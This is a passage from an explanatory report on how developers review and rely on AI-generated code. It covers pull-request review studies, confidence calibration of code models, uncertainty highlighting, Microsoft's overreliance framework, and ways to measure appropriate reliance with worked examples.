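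*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-authored pull requests within the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they often told an agent what to do next rather than evaluating the code separately. Human-authored pull requests were more likely to get a review from humans alone. Since both kinds came from the same projects, the difference can't simply be that agents work mainly in projects that don't review code.

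Pull request records can't show how many changes nobody read, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and the person who prompted the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that researchers have interpreted fast merges as a possible sign of either confidence or superficial review. Studies also disagree about whether projects accept agent pull requests more often or less often than human ones.

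Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. They found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agent-generated code than on human-written code. This might mean that the reviewers were more careful, that the code had more problems, or that the agents needed more explanation.

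Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) began with a human reviewing an agent's code. The researchers identified the author from the account that opened the pull request, so code that a developer generated with AI and submitted personally counted as human-written. The study therefore compares pull requests from agents' accounts with those from people's accounts, and many of the people's pull requests probably contain AI-generated code too.

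AI reviewers don't fully replace human reviewers. In 928 conversations, an agent was the first to comment on agent-generated code, and in 872 of these it was reviewing its own work. Self-review is a poor way to catch a misunderstanding like the one about the refund deadline. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, whereas human reviewers also asked about the code's purpose, discussed tests and shared knowledge.

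Projects adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' code suggestions but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Developers may have ignored some good AI suggestions, so adoption doesn't directly measure quality. A team that counts an AI comment as a completed review should at least check whether developers act on the comment.

### A review workflow with three levels

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with developers to design a workflow for reviewing agent changes that cover several files. It is meant to help reviewers focus their effort where the risk is highest. Reviewers start with the whole change, then move to individual files and then to small pieces of code.

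At the overview level, the reviewer learns what the agent built and why. They can choose a diagram of the system's structure, a diagram of its data flow, or a guided explanation written by a model. Another view shows how much text the model processed for each part, which might reveal parts it neglected or overcomplicated.

At the file level, the tool marks files and lines as riskier if developers have rarely changed them. An AI "judge" checks for faults and security problems and rates each area red, yellow or green. The reviewer inspects the red and yellow areas more closely. This level also includes a "security cage", which limits what the agent can do on the developer's computer and shows the reviewer those limits.

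At the code level, the tool divides the change into chunks. A chunk is the smallest group of edits that the reviewer can apply without breaking the program or its tests, and it may span several files. Each chunk links to the relevant parts of the developer's request and the model's recorded reasoning. The reviewer can approve the change chunk by chunk.

For the refund change, the data diagram might show the server's clock feeding into the deadline, so the reviewer could ask about time zones before reading any code. The file level might be less useful, because a newly written refund file has no change history, and if the judge makes the same assumption as the agent, it could mark the file green. Heander and colleagues recognise that the judge is as opaque as the agent and want the tool to present its verdicts as probabilities. A reviewer who skips everything marked green would be relying on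 the judge much as they might otherwise have relied on the agent.

The design began with a workshop in which 17 practitioners wrote down 64 challenges and sorted them into groups. When they voted on which group was the most dangerous, trust received 12 of the 17 votes. Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch solutions, which the researchers turned into a partly interactive prototype.

They then showed an animated demonstration of the prototype in an online survey. They received 97 responses and discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models, which left 43. About 15 of those respondents had attended one of the earlier workshops. The average ratings on a five-point scale were 3.50 for the overview, 3.69 for the file level and 3.91 for the code level. Sixty-three per cent expected the tool to reduce their total review effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging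 whether code was trustworthy.

Nobody reviewed code with the prototype for this evaluation. The ratings show that developers like the idea, particularly the chunks, but not whether it would help them catch more faults or finish sooner. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, helped fund the work and employs three of the five researchers. Respondents were most sceptical about the security cage, because teams usually set such limits when they configure the agent. Several also wanted to move freely between the levels instead of following a fixed order.

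### Can disclosure rules calibrate trust?

Many open-source projects now allow AI-generated contributions if contributors disclose them and a person takes responsibility for them. Disclosure can help reviewers judge how much to trust a change only if the label gives them useful information about that change.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of human-written changes and 8% of AI-written changes contain a defect. In a project where AI writes 10% of the changes, a reviewer without labels would assume the average rate of 5.3%. The 30-minute review from earlier examples, which catches 60% of defects, then saves time on average if an escaped defect would cause more than about 15.7 hours of work. An AI label raises the expected rate to 8% and lowers the break-even point to about 10.4 hours. The label changes the right decision only when an escaped defect would cause between 10.4 and 15.7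 hours of work.

Disclosure becomes less informative as AI use spreads, even if everyone is honest. If AI writes 90% of the changes, the average is already 7.7% and the break-even point is about 10.8 hours, so an AI label makes almost no difference. A reviewer would then learn more from the size of the change or the quality of its tests.

A single label also hides differences within a pull request. Jarmak points out that one may combine human-written code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. He recommends labelling the smallest unit whose label will survive until the code is merged. These labels can help a team investigate a failure later, even if they don't affect the original approval. But they don't show whether the code is correct or who will be responsible for it.

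Contributors have a reason not to disclose AI use if reviewers penalise it, as the non-adopters in the Chinese study did. Requiring extra checks for every AI-authored change would add to that incentive and waste time on changes that already come with good evidence.

Respondents to the practitioner survey wanted to know who had accepted responsibility. Asked what information would be most useful before a review, 33.9% picked the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-authored pull requests, compared with 16.3% for human-authored ones. Interest in the name of a maintenance owner, which doesn't show whether that person understands the code, hardly differed, at 12.6% and 13.8%.

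Rahman and colleagues suggest that people who submit AI-generated code should state which parts the AI generated, what they checked themselves, what evidence supports their claims and what remains uncertain. They haven't tested whether this improves approval decisions. For the refund change, a submitter might write, "The agent wrote the code and the tests. I added a test for a Los Angeles booking cancelled 50 hours before check-in, and it passes." The reviewer can run that test and see whether the guest gets the refund. If the submitter only ticks a box marked "AI-assisted", the reviewer has to think of the time-zone problem alone.

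## Can the tool show the developer which code needs checking?

A reviewer wouldn't have to think of the time-zone problem on their own if the coding tool could mark the lines most likely to be wrong. Most attempts to do this use the model's confidence, its estimate of how likely its code is to be correct. That helps only if low-confidence code is more likely to be faulty and developers respond by checking the right places.

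### Measuring a model's calibration

Model calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 suggestions a confidence of 80%, about 80 of them will be correct. Model calibration is a property of the tool and differs from calibrated trust, which describes the person using it.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the model's outputs into bands by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs:

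ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in band b, and N is the total number of outputs. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and 1 is the worst possible score.

Suppose a tool makes 200 suggestions with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 100 suggestions with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The ECE is:

(200/300) × 0.20 + (100/300) × 0.05 = 0.15

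A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful scores. In this example, 195 of the 300 suggestions (65%) are right. A tool that gave every suggestion a confidence of 65% would have an ECE of 0, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which suggestions to check. The original scores have a higher ECE, but they put the better suggestions in the higher band.

### Confidence in secure code

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 100 Python tasks, each designed to provoke a particular security weakness. Each model wrote 12,000 programs. In separate requests, the researchers asked the model how likely each program was to work and how likely it was to be secure. They then ran ordinary tests and simulated attacks on the programs.

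All three models were overconfident about security. About 34% of all GPT-4o-mini's programs counted as insecure despite the model's confidence of at least 80% that they were secure. Since only about 14% of its programs were secure, at least 70% of its high-confidence programs must have been insecure. The paper's discussion gives this figure as about 33%, but that is the share of all programs that were both high-confidence and insecure.

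Part of the error comes from how the study defined security. The researchers told the models to assume that the code worked when judging its security, but then counted any program that failed the ordinary tests as insecure. The error fell when they left those programs out:

| Model | Security ECE, all programs | Security ECE, working programs only | Programs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.29 | 64% |
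| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.29 | 86% |

Siddiq and colleagues sensibly recommend running functional tests before asking a model about security. This filter compared the models' answers with the question the models had actually received. It didn't change any of the answers, and a large error remained.

Confidence that code works is a poor guide to whether it is secure. The models were even worse at predicting whether their code worked, with an ECE of 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.77 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Even perfect predictions of whether the code worked would have left much of the security risk unknown, because only 31% to 44% of the working programs were secure, depending on the model. That share should be higher in everyday work, since these tasks were designed to provoke weaknesses. The researchers advise tool makers to ask separately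 how confident the model is that the code works and that it is secure.

Calibration was worse when the models had to fix known vulnerabilities in existing projects, which is closer to what coding agents do. One table in the paper gives an average security ECE of 0.70 to 0.73 for these fixes and another gives 0.60 to 0.89, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Many of the fixes didn't build, and the study counted those as insecure, but the ECE was still 0.50 to 0.52 among those that did.

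The researchers also tried using low confidence to choose standalone programs for automatic repair. At most 2.4% of the selected programs became secure, and two of the three models broke about 70% of the programs that had worked. On this evidence, low confidence is a better reason to have a person check the code than to have the same model repair it.

### Confidence in code revisions

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to correct confidence scores after the model has written the code. The study tested 14 open models on fixing bugs, fixing vulnerabilities and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment.

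A language model writes code in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one. The usual confidence score averages these probabilities. But most tokens in a code revision are routine, so the average can hide a low probability on the one choice that matters. Suppose the refund code has 50 tokens, and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 99% but gives its choice of clock only 30%. The average is still almost 98%. Lin and colleagues found that the lowest token probability was the best starting point overall.

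They then used *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to past examples whose outcomes are known:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × s + β))

Here, s is the raw score, and w and β are fitted parameters. The standard version uses one curve for the whole task. The researchers' local version groups similar revisions and fits a separate curve to each group.

With the lowest-probability score, one curve was enough to bring the ECE to 0.08 or less for bugs and vulnerabilities. The local version helped more with reviewers' comments, which are more varied. When the researchers counted a revision as correct if it moved the code closer to the version the humans had settled on, the ECE was 0.09 to 0.26 with one curve and 0.06 to 0.18 with several. Both ranges are for corrected scores, so they show the benefit of the local version over a single curve, not the overall benefit of correction.

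Scaling the average probability often gave every revision nearly the same confidence, like the tool that always shows 65%. When a static analysis tool judged vulnerability fixes, this happened with 11 of the 14 models, but with two when the researchers used the lowest probability instead.

The local results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the settings that gave the best calibration. They could find settings nearly as good with 20% to 40% of the test examples, but a team would still need those examples, their outcomes, and access to the token probabilities. None of the three measures of correctness involved running the code.

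A confidence score also can't expose an error when the model assigns the wrong answer a high probability. If everything in the booking system's code suggests London time, the model may give London time a probability of 99% even when it is wrong.

### Why a well-calibrated score may change nothing

A perfectly calibrated tool might give one change a 90% chance of being correct and another a 95% chance, which means their chances of containing a defect are 10% and 5%. The 30-minute review from earlier examples is worth doing above a defect rate of about 2% if an escaped defect causes 40 hours of work, and above about 17% if it causes 5 hours. Both changes therefore need a review in the 40-hour case, and neither does in the 5-hour case. A developer who ignored the difference between the two scores would make the same decisions.

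Developers may also have good reasons to disregard a score. Wang and colleagues showed 12 developers slides of a tool that displayed its confidence in a whole suggestion, highlighted uncertain tokens and indicated how familiar the model was with a file. One developer said of a 20% score, "maybe I have to tweak five lines, it's still a win". Another would choose a lower-scoring suggestion if it met their needs better. A third worried that the scores would lead people to accept suggestions without thinking or to reject good ones.

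The highlighted tokens seemed more useful to the developer who had dismissed the overall score, because they showed where to look. But these are reactions to slides, and Microsoft's *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI* reports that people generally aren't inclined to verify AI output.

### Highlighting doubtful code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlighting with 30 programmers at a large technology company. The programmers corrected faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model with no highlights, with highlights on the tokens Codex gave the lowest probability, or with highlights on the tokens a programmer would most likely need to edit.

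Highlighting the code most likely to be edited helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes. Highlights based on Codex's own probabilities had no benefit over code without highlights. In one example, the probability-based highlights marked a function's name, which was unusual but not necessarily wrong, while the highlights for likely edits marked a "1" that should have been "-1".

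However, the researchers created the successful highlights by having nine other people correct the same code and recording which tokens they changed. A real tool would have to predict the edits, because nobody would have corrected the code yet. The researchers suggest training it on records of how developers edit suggestions.

This result is compatible with the finding that the lowest token probability helps predict whether a revision is correct, because a score can help sort good revisions from bad ones without showing where the fault is. The least probable token may just be a variable name with many plausible alternatives. Lin and colleagues also adjusted their scores using known outcomes, while the highlights used the raw probabilities.

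Even when a tool's highlights are good, a developer who checks only the marked lines reads less code but may miss more faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lines are faulty, and the tool marks 8 of them along with 50 sound lines. If the developer spots 60% of the faults they read, reading everything finds 6 faults, and reading only the 58 marked lines finds about 5. But if the tool marks only 3 of the faulty lines, reading the marked lines finds about 2, and the developer can't tell from the screen that the tool missed the other 7.

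The timing of a warning may matter as well. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbot advice with 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a work presentation. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of manipulative recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect. Programming is a different task, but the result suggests a mark beside a doubtful line of code could work better than a general notice that AI makes mistakes.

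### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A tool can also explain its code, but explanations don't automatically lead to better checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants in total. Explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to check the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

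When the researchers made the task harder, people used the explanations more and relied less on wrong answers. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people were offered a bonus for correct work. The paper concludes that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, which fits the idea that developers weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. The studies tested decision-making rather than programming, and they predate coding agents.

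In the earlier low-stakes example, a 30-minute review saved an average of only 9 minutes of later work. If an explanation let the developer do an equally good review in 5 minutes, the review would be worthwhile. For the refund code, the explanation "This function compares the cancellation time with the deadline" would save the reviewer very little time. A worked example would save more: "A guest in Los Angeles cancels 51 hours before check-in and gets no refund." Anyone who knows the 48-hour rule can see that this is wrong without reading the code.

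Microsoft (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a summary of research on generative AI. Explanations designed for checking, first-person statements of uncertainty and AI critiques of the output can all reduce overreliance by making verification easier. But Microsoft warns that these measures can also increase overreliance, so product teams need to test them with their own users.

### Microsoft's framework for product teams

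Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) is a guide, based on this research, for people who build AI products. It covers tools whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a database or search results. Applying it to a coding assistant goes beyond that scope, because new code often has no source to compare it with.

The first part helps a team identify the risk by asking about three things:

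- **AI mistakes:** what kinds occur, how often, and how hard they are to notice. Rare mistakes may be harder to detect.
- **Impact:** what happens when users accept a mistake, and how this varies with the task and the stakes.
- **Users:** who is most likely to rely on the tool too much. Risk factors include little knowledge of AI or of the subject, an unfamiliar task and high overall trust in AI.

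The framework also suggests imagining the news headline that might appear if users relied on the product too much. For the hotel-booking site, the headline might be "Travel site kept refunds from guests who cancelled on time". The mistake is hard to notice, and the risk is highest when the developer is new to the booking system.

The second part sets three design goals. The table shows how a coding assistant might pursue them for the refund change.

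| Design goal | Possible feature |
|---|---|
| Give users a realistic idea of what the tool can do | A notice that the assistant often misses business rules that aren't written in the code |
| Signal when to verify | A mark beside the deadline calculation: "The request didn't specify a time zone, so this uses the server's" |
| Make verification easier | A short list of sample bookings in several cities, showing who gets a refund |

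Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from barriers they had observed in several studies. That is a reason to take the goals seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular feature achieves them. Highlighting low-probability tokens, one of the framework's examples of a signal, had no benefit in the experiment with 30 programmers, which the framework cites.

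The mark beside the deadline calculation avoids this weakness because it points to a gap in the request, which the developer can fill without interpreting a probability. But the assistant would have to detect that it had made an assumption, which is difficult when the existing code uses London time throughout. The sample bookings are a useful backup because, if one of them is in Los Angeles, the developer can spot the wrong result even when the assistant has marked nothing.

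## How can appropriate reliance be measured?

Sample bookings are worth showing only if they lead developers to approve fewer faulty changes without rejecting more sound ones. Testing this requires a measure of appropriate reliance. The acceptance rate is not such a measure, because careful and careless developers can have the same rate.

### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a tool makes the same 100 suggestions to two developers, Ana and Ben, and 80 are right. Ana accepts 78 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, while Ben accepts 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones.

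| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Overreliance (wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions) | 60% | 90% |
| Underreliance (right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions) | 2.5% | 10% |

Ana accepts fewer wrong suggestions and rejects fewer right ones than Ben does. Ben accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 90% of the wrong ones, so he would do just as well by rejecting one suggestion in ten at random.

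The acceptance rate also changes for reasons unrelated to judgement. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance improvements, so a team would raise its rate by giving its agents more documentation to write. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that acceptance varied with how often the developer had accepted earlier suggestions and with the version of the code editor.

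Some researchers have tried to improve the measure. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers often check a suggestion after accepting it, and recommended counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user keeps it and changes less than half of it. Users accepted 49.1% of suggestions by this standard. Both versions exclude suggestions that developers accepted and then threw away. But a wrong suggestion that nobody notices also stays in the code, so neither version would distinguish Ana from Ben.

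### How often people follow the AI, and how well they choose

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The overreliance rate combines the two.

They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from the person's own:

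γ = P(follows the AI | the AI's answer ≠ the person's own answer)

Cases where the person and the tool agree don't count, because we can't tell whose answer the person followed. To apply the framework to Ana and Ben, we therefore have to assume something about the code they would have written themselves. Suppose these 100 suggestions are the ones that differ from what each developer would have written, and that the developer's version would have been correct exactly when the tool's was wrong. A developer who rejects a suggestion uses their own version, and each piece of correct code scores one point.

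The framework compares four scores:

- **Baseline (R₀):** the better result of always following the AI and never following it. Always accepting scores 80 and never accepting scores 20, so the baseline is 80.
- **Benchmark (R):** the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. If that information is enough to identify every wrong suggestion, the benchmark is 100.
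- **Benchmark at the person's own reliance level (Rₘ):** the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the person did. Someone who has to accept 90 suggestions would take all 80 right ones and 10 wrong ones, and would reject the other 10 wrong ones, for a score of 90.
- **Actual score (B):** Ana gets 78 points from suggestions she accepts and 8 from wrong ones she replaces, for a total of 86. Ben gets 72 + 2 = 74.

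Guo and colleagues then divide the gap between the benchmark and the actual score into two losses, measured against the most that anyone could gain over the baseline:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Both developers have a reliance loss of (100 − 90) / 20 = 0.5, because both accept 90 suggestions when the ideal number is 80. Ana's discrimination loss is (90 − 86) / 20 = 0.2, and Ben's is (90 − 74) / 20 = 0.8.

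The distinction matters when a manager decides what to do about Ben. He needs a better way to tell good code from bad. Until he has one, telling him to trust the tool less because his overreliance rate is 90% would make his results worse. If he cut his acceptance rate to 80% and still chose blindly, he would accept 64 right suggestions and replace 4 wrong ones, scoring 68 instead of his current 74. He would score 80 by accepting everything.

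The right reliance level also depends on what a developer could have known. If developers had no way to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, an ideal decision-maker would accept all 100. Ben's 90% would then be underreliance, although the accept-or-reject table would still count his acceptance of 18 of the 20 wrong suggestions as overreliance. Guo and colleagues find a similar contradiction in earlier research. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, that suggests they follow it too little, yet under the usual definition most of their errors often count as following it too much.

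They applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so better explanations would need to help people recognise those questions. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from combining its answers with theirs.

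### Why the framework suits experiments better than teams

To use these measures, a researcher needs to know what each person would have done alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, and in 20 of them people answered first, saw the AI's advice and then decided whether to change their answer. This design also allows two popular measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Under the assumption above, Ana scores 97.5% on the first and 40% on the second, and Ben scores 90% and 10%.

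A developer who wrote every function in full before looking at the tool's version would lose most of the tool's benefit. The framework is also awkward to apply to code, because two different functions can both be right and developers often edit a suggestion instead of choosing between it and their own.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate because every pull request is different, so a researcher can't count how often the AI was right across many repeats of the same situation. The researcher can only set upper and lower limits on the benchmark. The upper limit assumes the ideal decision-maker already knew how each case turned out, and the lower limit groups similar cases together. For a team, the useful idea is that following the AI too often and following it at the wrong times are separate problems.

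### How the offloading score works

*Offloading Score*, from May 2026, measures how much of the work a developer hands to AI, without asking whether any particular answer was right. It compares what the developer did with an estimate of what the same work would have taken without AI. The calculation has four steps:

1. Software records the developer's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and language models turn the recording into a list of short steps, such as "edit the page layout" or "test the timer".
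2. A language model marks the steps in which the developer used AI.
3. The model replaces each marked step with the steps an average developer would have taken to reach the same result alone. The new list is the *counterfactual workflow*.
4. The score is the share of steps that the AI saved, (m − n) / m, where n is the number of steps the developer took and m is the number in the counterfactual workflow.

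Suppose a developer takes 20 steps and uses AI in four of them. If the model estimates that those four would have taken 24 steps by hand, the counterfactual workflow has 16 + 24 = 40 steps, and the score is (40 − 20) / 40 = 0.5.

The score depends heavily on step 3, because each unnecessary step the model adds to the counterfactual makes the developer look more reliant. In one real case, a developer accepted a set of AI changes that made an app work on phones, and the model replaced that one step with nine. The nine included running the tests and describing the change for the project's history, which a developer in a hurry might have skipped with or without AI.

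Twenty participants judged five of these replacements from their own work. More than 60% of the replacements got one of the top two ratings for plausibility, and 15% got one of the bottom two. Scores changed little when a different model wrote the replacements, although the two models could share a habit of adding steps.

### The study behind the score

Forty experienced freelancers each built one of four small web apps, such as a break timer or a project planner, using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the other half had four. Earlier research shows that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure of reliance should give the one-hour group a higher score.

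The average offloading score was higher in the one-hour group (0.451) than in the four-hour group (0.308, p = 0.018). AI wrote 15.2% of the final code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072), and self-reported mental effort hardly differed. The paper concludes that the offloading score is the more sensitive measure. That may be true, but the share of AI code was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group, and with only 20 people in each group, a p-value of 0.072 is weak evidence that this simpler measure fails.

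The same recordings show what developers delegated to the AI and what they did with its output. The one-hour group reused AI output directly in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group. The four-hour group more often rejected the output or used the AI for planning. Records of AI use for planning could also reveal reliance that begins before there is any code to accept.

### Ten questions and a threshold of 0.33

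A high offloading score isn't necessarily bad, so the researchers compared it with how well participants understood their own apps. After finishing, each participant answered ten questions about the code, such as what happens to subtasks when a user deletes the main task. A language model graded each answer against the code as incorrect (0), partially correct (0.33), mostly correct (0.67) or fully correct (1). The researchers treated an average of 0.33 as good enough and proposed calling reliance excessive when it leads to a lower average.

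Across all 40 participants, the correlation between offloading and recall was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance in a sample that small. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a group, about 30% of participants, with moderate to high offloading scores and good recall. But removing people who score high on both measures will almost always make a correlation more negative. There may be a good reason to treat this group separately, since five of the 11 who explained their tool use said they had used AI for features they couldn't build alone, and one described planning back and forth with the model. Testing this would require predicting which developers belong to the group before seeing their recall scores.

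The grades are uncertain too. The grader was GPT-5.2 according to the main text, but the smaller GPT-5-mini according to the appendix. The researchers compared the model's other labels with human judgements and found about 80% agreement, but they report no such check of the recall grades. The grader was also given only a few extracts of code, which software had selected by matching words, and was told to choose the lower grade when in doubt. A developer who correctly described code outside those extracts could therefore lose marks.

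The researchers chose the threshold of 0.30 as an illustration. A developer can pass with ten partially correct answers, or with three fully correct, one partially correct and six wrong, although these results show very different kinds of understanding. A developer with nine partially correct answers and one wrong one averages just under 0.30 and fails, so one changed grade can decide whether the developer counts as relying too much. The researchers suggest setting the threshold by testing programmers who have stayed productive over the long term, which nobody has yet done.

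The method would also be difficult for a team to use, because it records every click and keystroke, and many developers would object if their manager held the recordings. It seems better suited to research, or to developers who want to examine their own habits.

### What could a team record?

Teams have four options that take less effort. Each detects something different, and developers could game any of them if their manager made it a target.

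| Indicator | What it can detect | What it misses | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects | Reviewers who approve faulty code | Faults unlike the planted ones | Reject everything, or warn colleagues about the test |
| Later reverts | Faults serious enough for someone to undo the change | Unnoticed faults, quiet repairs and good code that reviewers rejected | Repair faults in new changes and never revert |
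| Review time | Approvals too quick to have involved reading | Slow but careless reviews | Leave the change open on the screen |
| Comprehension questions | Authors who can't explain their code | Mistakes that the author and the questioner share | Ask the AI for the answers |

**Seeded defects** are faults planted on purpose to see whether reviewers find them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests using planted errors to compare how often people rely on an AI with how often it is right. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous permission prompts worked similarly.

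Planting faults is the most direct of the four methods because the team knows the right answer in advance. It estimates the chance that a check finds a defect, which is d in the earlier expected-value formula. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so a small team would need to collect results for months. The test should also include changes the team knows to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Someone must also make sure that no planted fault reaches users.

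**Later reverts** are easy to count. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that projects reverted 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% from the agent Devin and 11.5% from people. These figures don't show who reviewed carelessly, because people give different agents different tasks. The study also found reverts by searching the messages attached to later changes, so it missed faulty code that someone rewrote without saying so.

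The numbers are also noisy for a single team. If a team merges 50 AI-written changes a month and reverts five of them on average, it will see eight or more reverts in about one month in eight by chance alone.

Counting other later changes, such as bug fixes, can also mislead, because the count can rise when developers are busier, even if the code is no worse. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers followed AI-labelled pull requests with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests. They also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often. The developers were busier in general, and the study found no clear sign of extra repair work.

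The choice of statistical method can change the result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in many ways. Fifteen of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent, but only three did when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project often changing together. A team that uses later changes as an indicator should therefore decide how to count them before it looks at the results.

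**Review time** is informative mainly at the extremes. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median merge time of 0.03 hours (just under two minutes) for agents' performance improvements and 2.65 hours for humans'. Nobody can study a large change in two minutes, although someone may have read it before the pull request opened. Long times are also ambiguous because they can include time when nobody is reading the change. Kraishan found that pull requests from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review.

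**Comprehension questions** test whether developers understand a change before merging it. The best questions ask what the program will do in a particular case, because a specific answer is easier to check than a general description. For example, a developer who has to say whether a guest in Los Angeles gets a refund may discover a time-zone mistake while working out the answer. A short conversation is harder to cheat on than a written form, because the developer can't easily pass each question to the AI.

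### When nobody knows the right answer

All the rates for Ana and Ben depend on knowing which suggestions were right, and a team usually doesn't know that when it merges a change. The refund mistake looks like good code until a guest complains, which could take months.

Rejected changes are harder still to assess, because most teams never find out whether they would have worked. A rejection is poor evidence that the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A team that tracks only reverts and complaints will therefore see some of its overreliance and none of its underreliance, and may conclude that it should always check more.

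*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends judging reliance by its eventual outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. It defines overreliance as relying on the AI and not getting the desired result. This is practical, but any judgement by outcome can misclassify a developer's bad luck as overreliance.

A delayed audit could fill in more of the table. Three months after Ana's 100 decisions, a colleague could thoroughly test a random 30 of the 90 suggestions she accepted and all 10 that she rejected. On average, the colleague would find 4 wrong suggestions among the 30, which implies 12 among the 90. The rejected group would contain 8 wrong suggestions and 2 right ones. That gives an overreliance rate of 12 out of 20, or 60%, and an underreliance rate of 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. The audit would require testing 40 suggestions instead of all 100.

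The same audit of Ben's work would find, on average, 6 faulty suggestions among 30. The difference between 4 and 6 could easily be due to chance, so the team would need to audit many more decisions before comparing individuals. The colleague doing the audit would also have to recognise the faults. If they test the refund code only with bookings in London, they will wrongly record that Ana was right to accept it.

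## Do these structures reduce defects?

An audit that shows how well one developer relies on AI can't show whether a framework would have improved that developer's code. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign teams or tasks to a reliance framework or to ordinary practice, then count the defects that reach users. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. Singh and colleagues randomised labels and complexity in code review, and Kang estimated how much GAIE would slow work down, but neither counted defects in work done under a framework.

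One obstacle to answering this question is that a trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of changes release a defect under ordinary practice, and a framework lowers this to 7%. Researchers would need about 1,350 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if they assigned whole teams to each group, because changes by the same team tend to be similar. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on single parts of a framework and from studies of how often AI-written code is faulty.

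### A review protocol against one sentence

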